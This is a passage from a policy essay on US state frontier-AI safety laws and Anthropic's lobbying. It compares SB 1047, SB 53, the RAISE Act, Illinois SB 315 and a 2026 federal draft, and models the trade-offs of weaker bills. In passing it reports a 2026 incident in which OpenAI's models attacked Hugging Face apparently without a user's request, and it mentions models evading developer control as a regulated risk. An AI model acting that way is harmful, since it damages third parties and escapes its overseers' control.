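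Critics of the industry think it feared liability most. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) gives this as the main reason so many companies opposed SB 1047, and Ball noted that liability was the only major provision to get much public debate. Astral Codex Ten pointed to Ron Conway, an investor close to Newsom who apparently lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's 2021 recall. Conway had access to Newsom, but this doesn't show that he changed the outcome.

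Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a less cynical explanation. Few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the AI industry, and many in the industry called it dangerous. An official in that position may decide that a veto is safer. If Kousser is right, the number and prominence of a bill's opponents can matter more than whether their complaints are accurate.

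These explanations all support the premise that SB 1047 was hard to pass, but it wasn't hopeless. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the bills the Legislature passed in 2024 (CalMatters, 2025), so a bill that reached his desk usually became law. He also waited until almost the last moment to veto this one. However, SB 1047 faced unusually heavy opposition. The San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, counted 165 opponents on the industry side.

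The same explanations give less support to Anthropic's 2024 requests. If fear of liability drove the opposition, the bill needed to lose its liability provisions, but Anthropic had called liability the core of its own proposal. Other opponents objected to any state law regulating frontier models, and narrower penalties would not satisfy them. OpenAI thought the federal government should regulate AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. A week after the August amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto, arguing that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. The House Science Committee Democrats said the remaining problems lay in the bill's "underlying construct".

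Wiener's account of the early negotiations supports the same conclusion. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he had sent a draft to several future opponents before introducing the bill. Some didn't respond, and others called it reasonable but later opposed it. He also said that opponents attacked a much broader bill than the one he had written. His account is self-interested, but if it is even roughly right, much of the opposition would have continued no matter how the bill was amended.

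### What the 2024 concessions bought

Newsom vetoed the bill despite the concessions of August 2024. A critic can conclude that Wiener gave up early fines and the Frontier Model Division for nothing, and might as well have sent Newsom the original. A defender can reply that if Newsom would not sign the milder bill, he would certainly not have signed the harsher one. Both views can be true, and on either one, Californians did not lose a law they would otherwise have had. If the amendments did lasting damage, it was by changing what legislators asked for afterwards.

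A concession can be sensible even if the bill still fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the original bill had a 20% chance of becoming law and the amendments removed a quarter of its value. Ignoring any later laws, the amendments would be worthwhile if they raised the chance above about 27% (0.2 ÷ 0.75). Doubling it to 40% would easily meet that test, but a veto would still have been more likely than not.

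The calculation is much less favourable if the amendments removed most of the bill's value. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that Wiener had watered the bill down until its value was mainly symbolic. If the amended bill was worth 30% as much as the original, its chance of passing would have had to rise from 20% to 67% to make up for the loss. Marcus probably overstates the loss, because the amended bill still included audits, a duty of reasonable care and court orders before harm occurred.

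Anthropic defended its July requests mostly on their merits, and only partly as a way to win support for the bill. Someone who rejects its argument about the state's expertise cannot justify the requests solely as a way to help the bill pass, because the requests didn't address the complaints of the opponents who mattered most.

### What had changed by September 2025

The argument that a bill could pass because it was weaker looks more convincing for SB 53. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he had built the first draft from SB 1047's two least controversial parts. In a committee analysis, the California Assembly described the final bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) calls the decision to leave out SB 1047's limits on deployment "political rather than technical", meaning that legislators had not found such limits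 unworkable.

The bill's weakness was only one of several differences, however. Newsom now had recommendations from a working group of experts he had chosen, which he had lacked in 2024. By Wiener's count, two of the group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047, which made it hard for SB 1047's opponents to dismiss the group's report. When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as building on that report and published a statement from the three leaders saying the law moved California towards their principles.

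National politics had also changed by June 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025) announced the working group's report and contrasted it with the proposed ban. Signing an AI safety law now let Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, present California as doing what Washington would not. He might have found a somewhat stronger bill attractive for the same reason.

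The industry was also quieter. According to Transformer, companies complained mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers, and their complaints were now about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. But they were still fighting regulation. Meta set up a political fund in California that August, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed a national one. Transformer also reported concern that Newsom's need for the industry's money might lead him to veto even this bill. Ball put the chance that Newsom would sign it by the end of September at roughly 75%.

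Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. KQED thought the endorsement might help convince him, and Wiener said he was grateful for it. Anthropic was one of the few companies the bill covered, and it was publicly telling the governor that it could comply and wanted the law. But Amodei had already told Newsom in 2024 that companies like his could probably manage SB 1047's burdens, and Newsom vetoed that bill. The endorsement of SB 53 probably helped somewhat, but it is unlikely to have made the difference by itself.

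Because all of this changed in the same year, nobody can say how much the bill's weakness helped it pass. The evidence that it helped is strongest for liability. The bill's author says that a liability law failed, industry had fought over liability more than anything else, and Newsom's experts did not recommend trying again.

The argument that a bill had to be weaker to pass justifies a concession only if the bill would have failed without it. That argument is much less convincing for the cuts of late August and early September. Newsom's advisers had recommended outside checks, which the audits would have provided, and even the higher maximum fine would have been trivial for the companies concerned. Newsom's office may have insisted on some of the cuts during the late talks, but no public record shows that he would have vetoed the July draft.

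### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show where the remaining disagreement lies. In it, a strong law is worth 1, a weak law 0.3, and no law 0, and only the law in force at the end counts.

Suppose advocates push the strong bill, which has a 0.2 chance of passing. If it fails, a strong law has a 0.4 chance of passing later. The expected value is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.52.

Now suppose they push the weak bill, which has a 0.8 chance of passing, close to the rate at which Newsom signed bills of all kinds in 2024. If it fails, a strong law again follows with probability 0.4, which contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If it passes, it is worth 0.3 + 0.7*r*, where *r* is the chance that a strong law later replaces it, adding 0.7. The total expected value is 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7*r*) + 0.08.

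| Chance that a strong law replaces the weak one (*r*) | Total for pushing the weak bill | Total for pushing the strong bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.544 | 0.52 |
| about 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.432 | 0.52 |

When *r* is 0.4, the weak law has no effect on the prospects of a strong one, and pushing the weak bill is slightly better. If the weak law reduces those prospects from 0.4 to below about 0.36, pushing the strong bill is better, even though the weak bill is four times as likely to pass.

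The break-even value of *r* depends on the other estimates. Someone who thinks the strong bill had only a 0.05 chance of passing should accept the weak bill if *r* is above about 0.2. Someone who values the weak law at 0.2 instead of 0.3 should accept it only if *r* is above about 0.44, which means that passing the weak law would have to make a later strong law more likely than the strong bill's failure would.

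The example leaves out timing, and timing favours the weak bill. A weak law that takes effect now may prevent a disaster while legislators are still arguing about a strong one. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should give timing a lot of weight if they think the weak law would prevent any harm.

It also leaves out what happened in California, where legislators passed a weak law after a strong bill failed. If a weak law passes half the time when a bill fails and no strong law follows, pushing the strong bill is worth 0.592, and pushing the weak one is better only when *r* is above about 0.45. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 easier to pass. The California Governor's Office announced the expert group on the day of the veto, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), and the group's report became the basis of SB 53. Bailey (2024)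 foresaw something like this in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, arguing that the veto could clear the way for more pragmatic policy.

This counts in favour of having fought for a strong bill in 2024, but it doesn't count much against endorsing SB 53 a year later. By then Newsom had already rejected a strong bill and his experts had said nothing about liability, so a second attempt probably had a worse chance than the first. It is therefore easier to defend Anthropic's 2025 decision than its 2024 requests by arguing that a stronger bill would not have passed.

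The assumed 0.4 probability that a strong law follows a failure may also be too high. California's next major safety law after the veto of SB 1047 was much milder. Astral Codex Ten reported that many of the bill's supporters had warned after the veto that the industry had turned down the best deal it would ever get, and that people hostile to technology would write the next bill. If the chance of a later strong law is only 0.2, whether or not a weak one has passed, pushing for the strong bill is worth 0.36 and pushing for the weak one is worth 0.392.

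### Whether modest first laws grow stronger

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a law changes the politics of later laws. According to Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a law gives some groups resources and a reason to organise, and it also changes what officials and the public know and expect. Either effect can help or hinder a later, stronger law. Disclosures under SB 53 might reveal how poor some safety plans are and create demand for a minimum standard, or they might persuade legislators that they have already dealt with AI safety.

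In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted because it reshaped the industry and left few companies able to restore the old system. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but created no comparable group with a strong interest in keeping them closed, and later Congresses reopened many of them. By this reasoning, cutting the audits from SB 53 may have done more political damage than their 2030 start date suggests. A requirement to hire auditors would have created a profession with a financial interest in defending and extending the law. Without those auditors, SB 53 depends more on watchdog groups and journalists, who have far less money than the companies they watch.

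Michael Pahle and colleagues are more encouraging in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). Drawing on Germany and California, they argue that early, politically easier climate measures can prepare the way for stricter ones, for example when support for renewable energy lowers its cost and builds an industry that wants more of it. The early measure has to remove an obstacle to the later one. Anthropic named such an obstacle in 2024, when it argued that nobody knew enough about which safety practices work. Similarly, Ball told Lawfare soon after the veto that openness about safety plans would help clarify what "reasonable care" means. If SB 53's published frameworks and incident reports reduce that uncertainty, they will weaken the best argument against a standard of safety.

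American drug regulation is the closest historical parallel, because it began with a law that was largely about honesty. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and adulterated products but did not require manufacturers to test drugs for safety. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the authorities could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked.

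So a law about honesty can grow into one that sets a standard of safety. In this case, that took 32 years and a mass poisoning, which came after a stronger bill had been stuck in Congress for several years. Congress moved faster on air pollution. It passed a weak law in 1967 that left most standards to the states, then replaced it with national standards in 1970, during a surge of public concern about the environment. But the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left tens of thousands of chemicals on the market with little testing, and Congress did not overhaul it for 40 years, even after a court overturned most of a federal asbestos ban in 1991.

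A handful of famous cases aren't enough to estimate *r*, but they suggest that weak laws usually get stronger only after a disaster or a wave of public anger. So a weak first law, like liability, works much better if smaller accidents happen before the enormous one.

SB 53 has fit this pattern so far. In November 2025, six weeks after Newsom signed the law, Wiener said he had no plans to update it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that if California never signed another AI safety law, this one would be "nowhere near good enough". The pressure to strengthen the law came in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face hack.

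If legislators respond by restoring the July 2025 wording on loss of control, they will only have reversed one of the late cuts. A new liability clause or a minimum standard for safety plans would be much better evidence that a weak first law can lead to a strong one.

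## Whether SB 53 lowered expectations for later state laws

New York's legislature passed a stricter AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. By March 2026, New York had replaced most of the RAISE Act with California's wording. This is the most important case for the claim that Anthropic lowered expectations, because it shows what legislators wanted before SB 53 passed and what they accepted afterwards.

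The claim is that legislators asked for less than they would have if Anthropic had taken a different position. Comparing later laws with SB 1047 and SB 53 isn't enough to show whether this is true. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 could by itself have made legislators cautious enough to pass a weaker law, and even a law stricter than SB 53 might have been stricter still without Anthropic's influence.

Anthropic could have lowered expectations for later state laws in two ways. Officials who are unsure about a bill, or want to weaken it, could reason or tell others that a rule must be too strict if even the safety-minded company objects to it. Other states could also take SB 53 as their model and stop at its requirements. That could happen even if nobody outside California cared what Anthropic thought, but Anthropic would then be responsible only as far as it had made SB 53 weaker or helped it pass.

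### New York's bill as the legislature passed it

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to write and publish a "safety and security protocol", a term SB 1047 also used, and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

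They also had to have "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and could not release a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek injunctive relief and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of any of these rules and up to $30 million for later ones.

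New York's legislators went further than California's had on pre-harm enforcement, the issue Anthropic had fought hardest in 2024. If a developer's published plan left out any test of whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the attorney general could have argued under New York's bill that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, and sought both a fine and a court order before anyone was hurt. SB 1047 as passed allowed only the court order unless the danger was imminent.

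The bill was weaker than SB 1047 in other ways. It didn't tell courts to weigh the quality of a developer's plan after a catastrophe, and it didn't require independent audits. The original version required outside auditors, but legislators had already removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Some later accounts describe the RAISE Act as an attempt to build on SB 53. That can't be true of the text New York's legislature passed in June, because Wiener didn't add safety plans to SB 53 until July. Both houses voted to allow fines before any harm occurs, nearly a year after Anthropic objected to such fines in its letter on California's SB 1047. Their vote is evidence against the broadest version of the claim that Anthropic's position gave legislators cover to pass weaker bills.

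### Jack Clark's objections

Anthropic commented on the RAISE Act itself that same month. Jack Clark, one of its founders, wrote on social media that the company had given feedback and that the bill had improved, but that he still had concerns:

- Some key definitions were too broad or unclear for developers to know how to comply.
- A developer might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action.
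- The definition of a safety incident was so broad, and the 72-hour deadline so short, that companies would report trivial events and be distracted from serious ones.
- The state could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

Clark also wrote that state proposals should focus narrowly on transparency, and that a single national rule would be ideal.

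Bores replied that parts of this were misleading. The bill covered only companies that could afford more than $100 million in computing power, and courts usually reserve the largest fines for severe violations. Financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the bill required only a short first report. He thought guaranteeing developers a chance to fix violations before the state could act would leave it practically unable to enforce the law.

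The text supports Bores on smaller companies. A developer that had not spent $100 million on training frontier models was exempt, and each penalty had to reflect the severity of the violation. Clark's argument about incidents was stronger. The definition of an incident included "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which probably happens at a large developer every day. An event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which would exclude most such uses, but a company with three days to decide might well report the doubtful cases too.

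Some safety advocates accused Clark of opposing and misrepresenting the bill. He did not request a veto, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, did. But Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* listed his concerns alongside that group's, and an official looking for a reason to oppose the bill could have cited them. Nine months later, New York also ended up with roughly the narrow transparency rules he preferred.

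### How Hochul rewrote the bill

In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill that the legislature has already passed, which legislators then enact as "chapter amendments" in the next session. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, with few changes, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling". Another saw little difference between this and a veto. Large developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, so a New York copy would mainly have let a second attorney general punish them for the same violations.

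Legislators refused to accept a straight copy of SB 53, and for a time a veto looked likely, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Hochul and legislators reached a compromise on 19 December 2025. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) explains that Hochul signed the original bill and legislators agreed to make her changes the following year. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

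The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, does not include the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk or the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. Like SB 53, it requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it. The bill has no clause on injunctions, and it cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The most demanding duties now apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but has little revenue can avoid them. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that the provisions taken from SB 53 were about a 95% match for California's text.

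The new definition of a reportable incident also comes from California's law. The June bill required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Now they must report the theft only if it causes death or injury.

New York may already have missed some information because of the change. The original RAISE Act would have taken effect in March 2026, but the amendments delayed it until January 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The original RAISE Act probably would have, because it covered models that acted without a user's request in a way that showed increased risk. This assumes that the models were also in use in New York, since the act applied only there.

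Legislators did win some concessions, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the main ones. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed. They must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the law. Bores said that he and his colleagues had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

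The new office can write regulations and add reporting or publication requirements without a new vote in the legislature, a power no California agency has under SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press judged the two states' laws nearly indistinguishable in their effect, which underrates this difference. If the office required reports of stolen weights, it would close one of the gaps that the rewriting opened. It probably could not restore the ban on unsafe releases, which is a different kind of rule.

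### Who asked for California's text

Hochul's stated reason, in her signing memorandum, was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This resembles Clark's complaint about unclear definitions, and it is the closest thing to evidence of political cover. But companies complain of vagueness about almost any regulation, so Hochul could have heard it from many of them. Her changes also went far beyond clearer definitions and included cutting a fine by 90%.

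Reporters who followed the negotiations named other organisations. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, publicly urged Hochul to match California's framework. "We've just created a national standard, which is what the country needs", she said of the result she hoped for. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the investor Ron Conway had opposed the bill for months and that both he and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) names NetChoice, another trade group, and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. Lapowsky reported that the network spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York that year.

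In the week that Hochul proposed her rewrite, Leading the Future, a political fund funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, also ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the fund had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and supporters of the bill had raised about $250,000 for her too. Lapowsky's sources added that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul went further than one of the main lobby groups had wanted. Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach.

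None of this rules out private requests from Anthropic. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that "AI companies and startups" had been suggesting that the act mirror SB 53 more closely, a description that could fit almost any company in the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the law after Hochul signed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic's support shows that it was content with the compromise, but not that it had asked for it.

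The evidence that New York copied SB 53 is much stronger. The industry could respectably ask for SB 53's terms instead of a veto, and Hochul could sign terms that another Democratic governor had already signed. In January 2026, Newsom boasted that New York had "adopted our approach".

It is harder to say whether New York would have had a stronger law without SB 53. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that insiders considered a veto unlikely, "especially following the passage of SB 53", but feared that Hochul would weaken the bill. SB 53 may therefore have helped both to save the RAISE Act and to weaken it. Without California's text to draw on, Hochul might have signed something closer to the June bill, demanded different cuts, or rejected it.

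New York's law is good evidence that SB 53 lowered a later law's requirements, but fairly poor evidence that Anthropic did, because critics still have to connect SB 53's weakness with the company. The San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, but that figure doesn't show which provisions its lobbyists favoured. The public evidence on the late cuts to SB 53 points more towards the bill's opponents. Anthropic's endorsement probably did help SB 53 somewhat, and so helped to create the text that Hochul copied.

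### Illinois and the return of audits

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Less than a year earlier, California's legislators had cut much the same requirement from SB 53, under which audits would have started two years later, in 2030.

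Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that Illinois legislators also modelled their act in significant part on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They chose New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents over California's 15 days, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), and set the same maximum fines as New York. So a state can copy SB 53 and still require more than it does, because legislators who don't have to write the basic duties themselves can argue about what to add.

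If neither a developer's published plan nor the law required testing whether a model could help someone make nerve agents, a compliance auditor could find nothing wrong when the developer didn't run that test. But if the developer had promised the test and skipped it, an auditor would be much more likely than an outside watchdog to notice.

The strictest state's law also matters more than the number of states with laws, because the same few companies operate in all of them. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to leave Illinois to avoid an audit, and an audit of its safety practices would find much the same thing wherever its customers live. Illinois has therefore made up for some of what California and New York gave up.

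Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 in Illinois is evidence against the idea that it always favours the weaker bill. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), it would have protected developers from civil liability when people used their models to cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. This would have removed outcome-based deterrence, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal for SB 1047.

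Anthropic instead supported an audit bill, SB 3261. According to Fortune (2026), its other main provisions would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and to report incidents, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. So by 2026 the company was willing to support liability for some harms and more than disclosure alone, which Clark had recommended to the states a year earlier.

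A critic could answer that Anthropic risked little by taking these positions. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and liability for harm to children does not cover catastrophes. It is unclear whether Anthropic took a position on SB 315, the bill that became law. Support for an audit requirement that might bind the company within two years would be better evidence than opposition to a bill that was already unlikely to pass.

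### California's voluntary auditors

Newsom signed two laws on auditing in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither restores the audit requirement that legislators cut from SB 53. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations", supervised by the Government Operations Agency, to assess AI systems, but developers may choose whether to use them. The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. Tech trade associations still opposed the bill. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

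The new organisations could examine more than a compliance auditor does. A California Assembly committee analysis likens them to "super-auditors" who can judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. They could tell a developer that its plan should include a test for nerve agents, even though no law requires one. They resemble the private regulators Amodei suggested to Newsom in 2024, except that a developer with a poor plan does not have to bring in a super-auditor.

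The two laws may matter more for the supply of auditors, which was the concern behind the 2030 start date in SB 53's abandoned audit clause. A registry and professional standards should help auditors establish themselves sooner, and Illinois will give them paying clients from 2028. If California legislators propose compulsory audits again, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them.

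### A modest bill that failed in Utah

In a starker example from Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, in early 2026. The bill would have required developers of certain models to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and would have protected whistleblowers. PYMNTS, a financial news site, reported that the maximum penalty was $1 million and that a committee approved the bill unanimously.

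The White House's Office of Intergovernmental Affairs then declared itself "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable", in a one-sentence memorandum, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter went to the Republican majority leader of the state senate. The bill died, and the local broadcaster's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* blames federal pressure.

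HB 286 required no more of developers on catastrophic risk than SB 53 does, and its sponsor was from the president's own party. The White House called the bill unfixable, making clear that no amendment would help. This weakens the argument that safety advocates should accept modest bills because they pass. A legislator gains nothing by asking for less when the opponent objects to any state law. It doesn't follow that Fiefia should have asked for more, since a stricter bill might have lost in committee before the White House noticed it. But the outcome in Utah had nothing to do with what Anthropic had said about SB 1047 or with the contents of SB 53.

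### Comparing the laws

The table covers the laws that place duties on developers, with the RAISE Act in both versions.

| Law | Safety standard | Liability for catastrophes | Independent audits | Maximum penalty | Incident deadline | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Appropriate safeguards; no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Nothing added | None | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | 72 hours | Clark listed concerns |
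| SB 53, September 2025 | Developer follows its own framework | Nothing added | None | $1 million | 15 days | Endorsed |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Developer follows its own framework | Nothing added | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | 72 hours | Supported the deal in December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Disclosure of the developer's own safety practices | Only the attorney general can enforce the act | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | 72 hours | Not clear; supported the audit bill SB 3261 |

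Since SB 53, states have adopted stricter rules on reporting and checking, but not on safety itself. New York and Illinois shortened the reporting deadline and raised the fine for repeat violations, and Illinois added audits. No state has added liability for catastrophes or brought back the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which New York's legislature had passed before SB 53 became law.

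The copying of SB 53 explains this better than the idea that officials treated Anthropic's objections as the limit of what was reasonable. If they had, the 72-hour deadline should have been among the first provisions dropped. Anthropic had asked California to lengthen it in 2024, and Clark criticised it again in 2025. New York's legislators fought to keep it, and Illinois then adopted it. The states did take SB 53's basic design, in which each developer writes the rules that bind it.

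Anthropic's advocacy does not account for that whole design. The company argued for liability in 2024 and against immunity in 2026, so its public positions don't explain why no state has added liability. They could more easily explain why the laws lack a safety standard, because Anthropic argued that states should not set one. But Newsom had vetoed a bill with such a standard, his expert group had recommended disclosure, and a fund with $100 million was threatening legislators who wanted more. Any of these could have produced the same laws even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

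The evidence that requirements rose is just as hard to interpret. The attack on Hugging Face came a few days after Pritzker signed SB 315, so it can't explain why Illinois required audits. But Newsom signed California's auditing laws two months after the attack, when even OpenAI was asking the state for stronger rules. Those laws may reflect alarm about the incidents of 2026 more than any change in what legislators thought of SB 53.

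The four texts in the table are also not independent of one another. Officials in New York and Illinois knew what California had done and could react against it as well as imitate it. Some Illinois legislators may have voted for audits partly because California had cut them, in which case a weakness in SB 53 helped make a later law stronger.

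## The 2026 federal draft and the overriding of state laws

The states' stricter audits and reporting deadlines would have little effect if Congress overrode them. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices.

### Ceilings and floors

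A federal law can override state laws in two ways. *Floor preemption* overrides weaker state rules but lets stricter ones stand, while *ceiling preemption* bars states from having stricter rules on the same matter. For example, New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. If Congress set a seven-day deadline with floor preemption, it would shorten California's deadline and leave the 72-hour deadlines in place. With ceiling preemption, developers would have seven days in every state.

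The same few companies operate in all the large states, so without a federal law they mostly have to meet the strictest state's rule. With a federal floor, they must meet either that rule or the federal one, whichever is stricter. With a federal ceiling, they need only meet the federal rule, so if it is weaker than the strictest state's, the public has less protection than it would with no federal law.

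The gap can also grow. State legislators raised *s* several times between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress passed no federal AI law. Under a ceiling, only Congress could respond to a new danger.

Technology companies want a ceiling because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, of which legislators enacted 131 in 2025. The frontier safety laws are few, cover a handful of companies and share much of their wording, so overriding them alone would presumably save far less.

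Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a more political reason in a response to critics that Mowshowitz reprinted. He wrote that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. If those members hold the deciding votes, it may be impossible to pass a federal law that lets states set stricter rules, and advocates would have to choose between a law that blocks stricter state rules and no federal law.

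Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued in May 2026 that such a deal would now require larger concessions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had been offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. That offer looked untenable after Illinois's legislature passed mandatory audits. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Under a federal ceiling, they would lose this bargaining power as well as the laws themselves.

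### What the draft would require

The draft's basic duties resemble those in state law. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

They would also have to let independent evaluators periodically assess them and their models. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

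Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. No other federal department or official could suspend the model.

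A developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent might fall outside this power, because the three causes listed in reports of Anthropic's draft do not include chemical weapons. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does include them.

The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it would leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Cimino added that it would preserve state whistleblower laws and the common law on liability. Victims could therefore still sue after a catastrophe, but states would lose most of their power to act before one. Anthropic had asked California for a similar division in 2024, though it now also wanted the federal government to be able to stop a model before it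 did harm.

### Anthropic's conditions in June

Anthropic (2026) had published its own test for preemption four months earlier, in its Advanced AI Framework. It said that Congress should not override state law without "a rigorous federal regime that meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, it said, Congress should override state law only on the functions it had chosen to take over, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

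The framework shows how far Anthropic had moved since its 2024 letters. It proposed civil penalties that rise with a company's global revenue and a public report on each developer's overall risks at least every six months. It also suggested ways for an agency to stop a model before it did any harm. An agency could act in any of four cases:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
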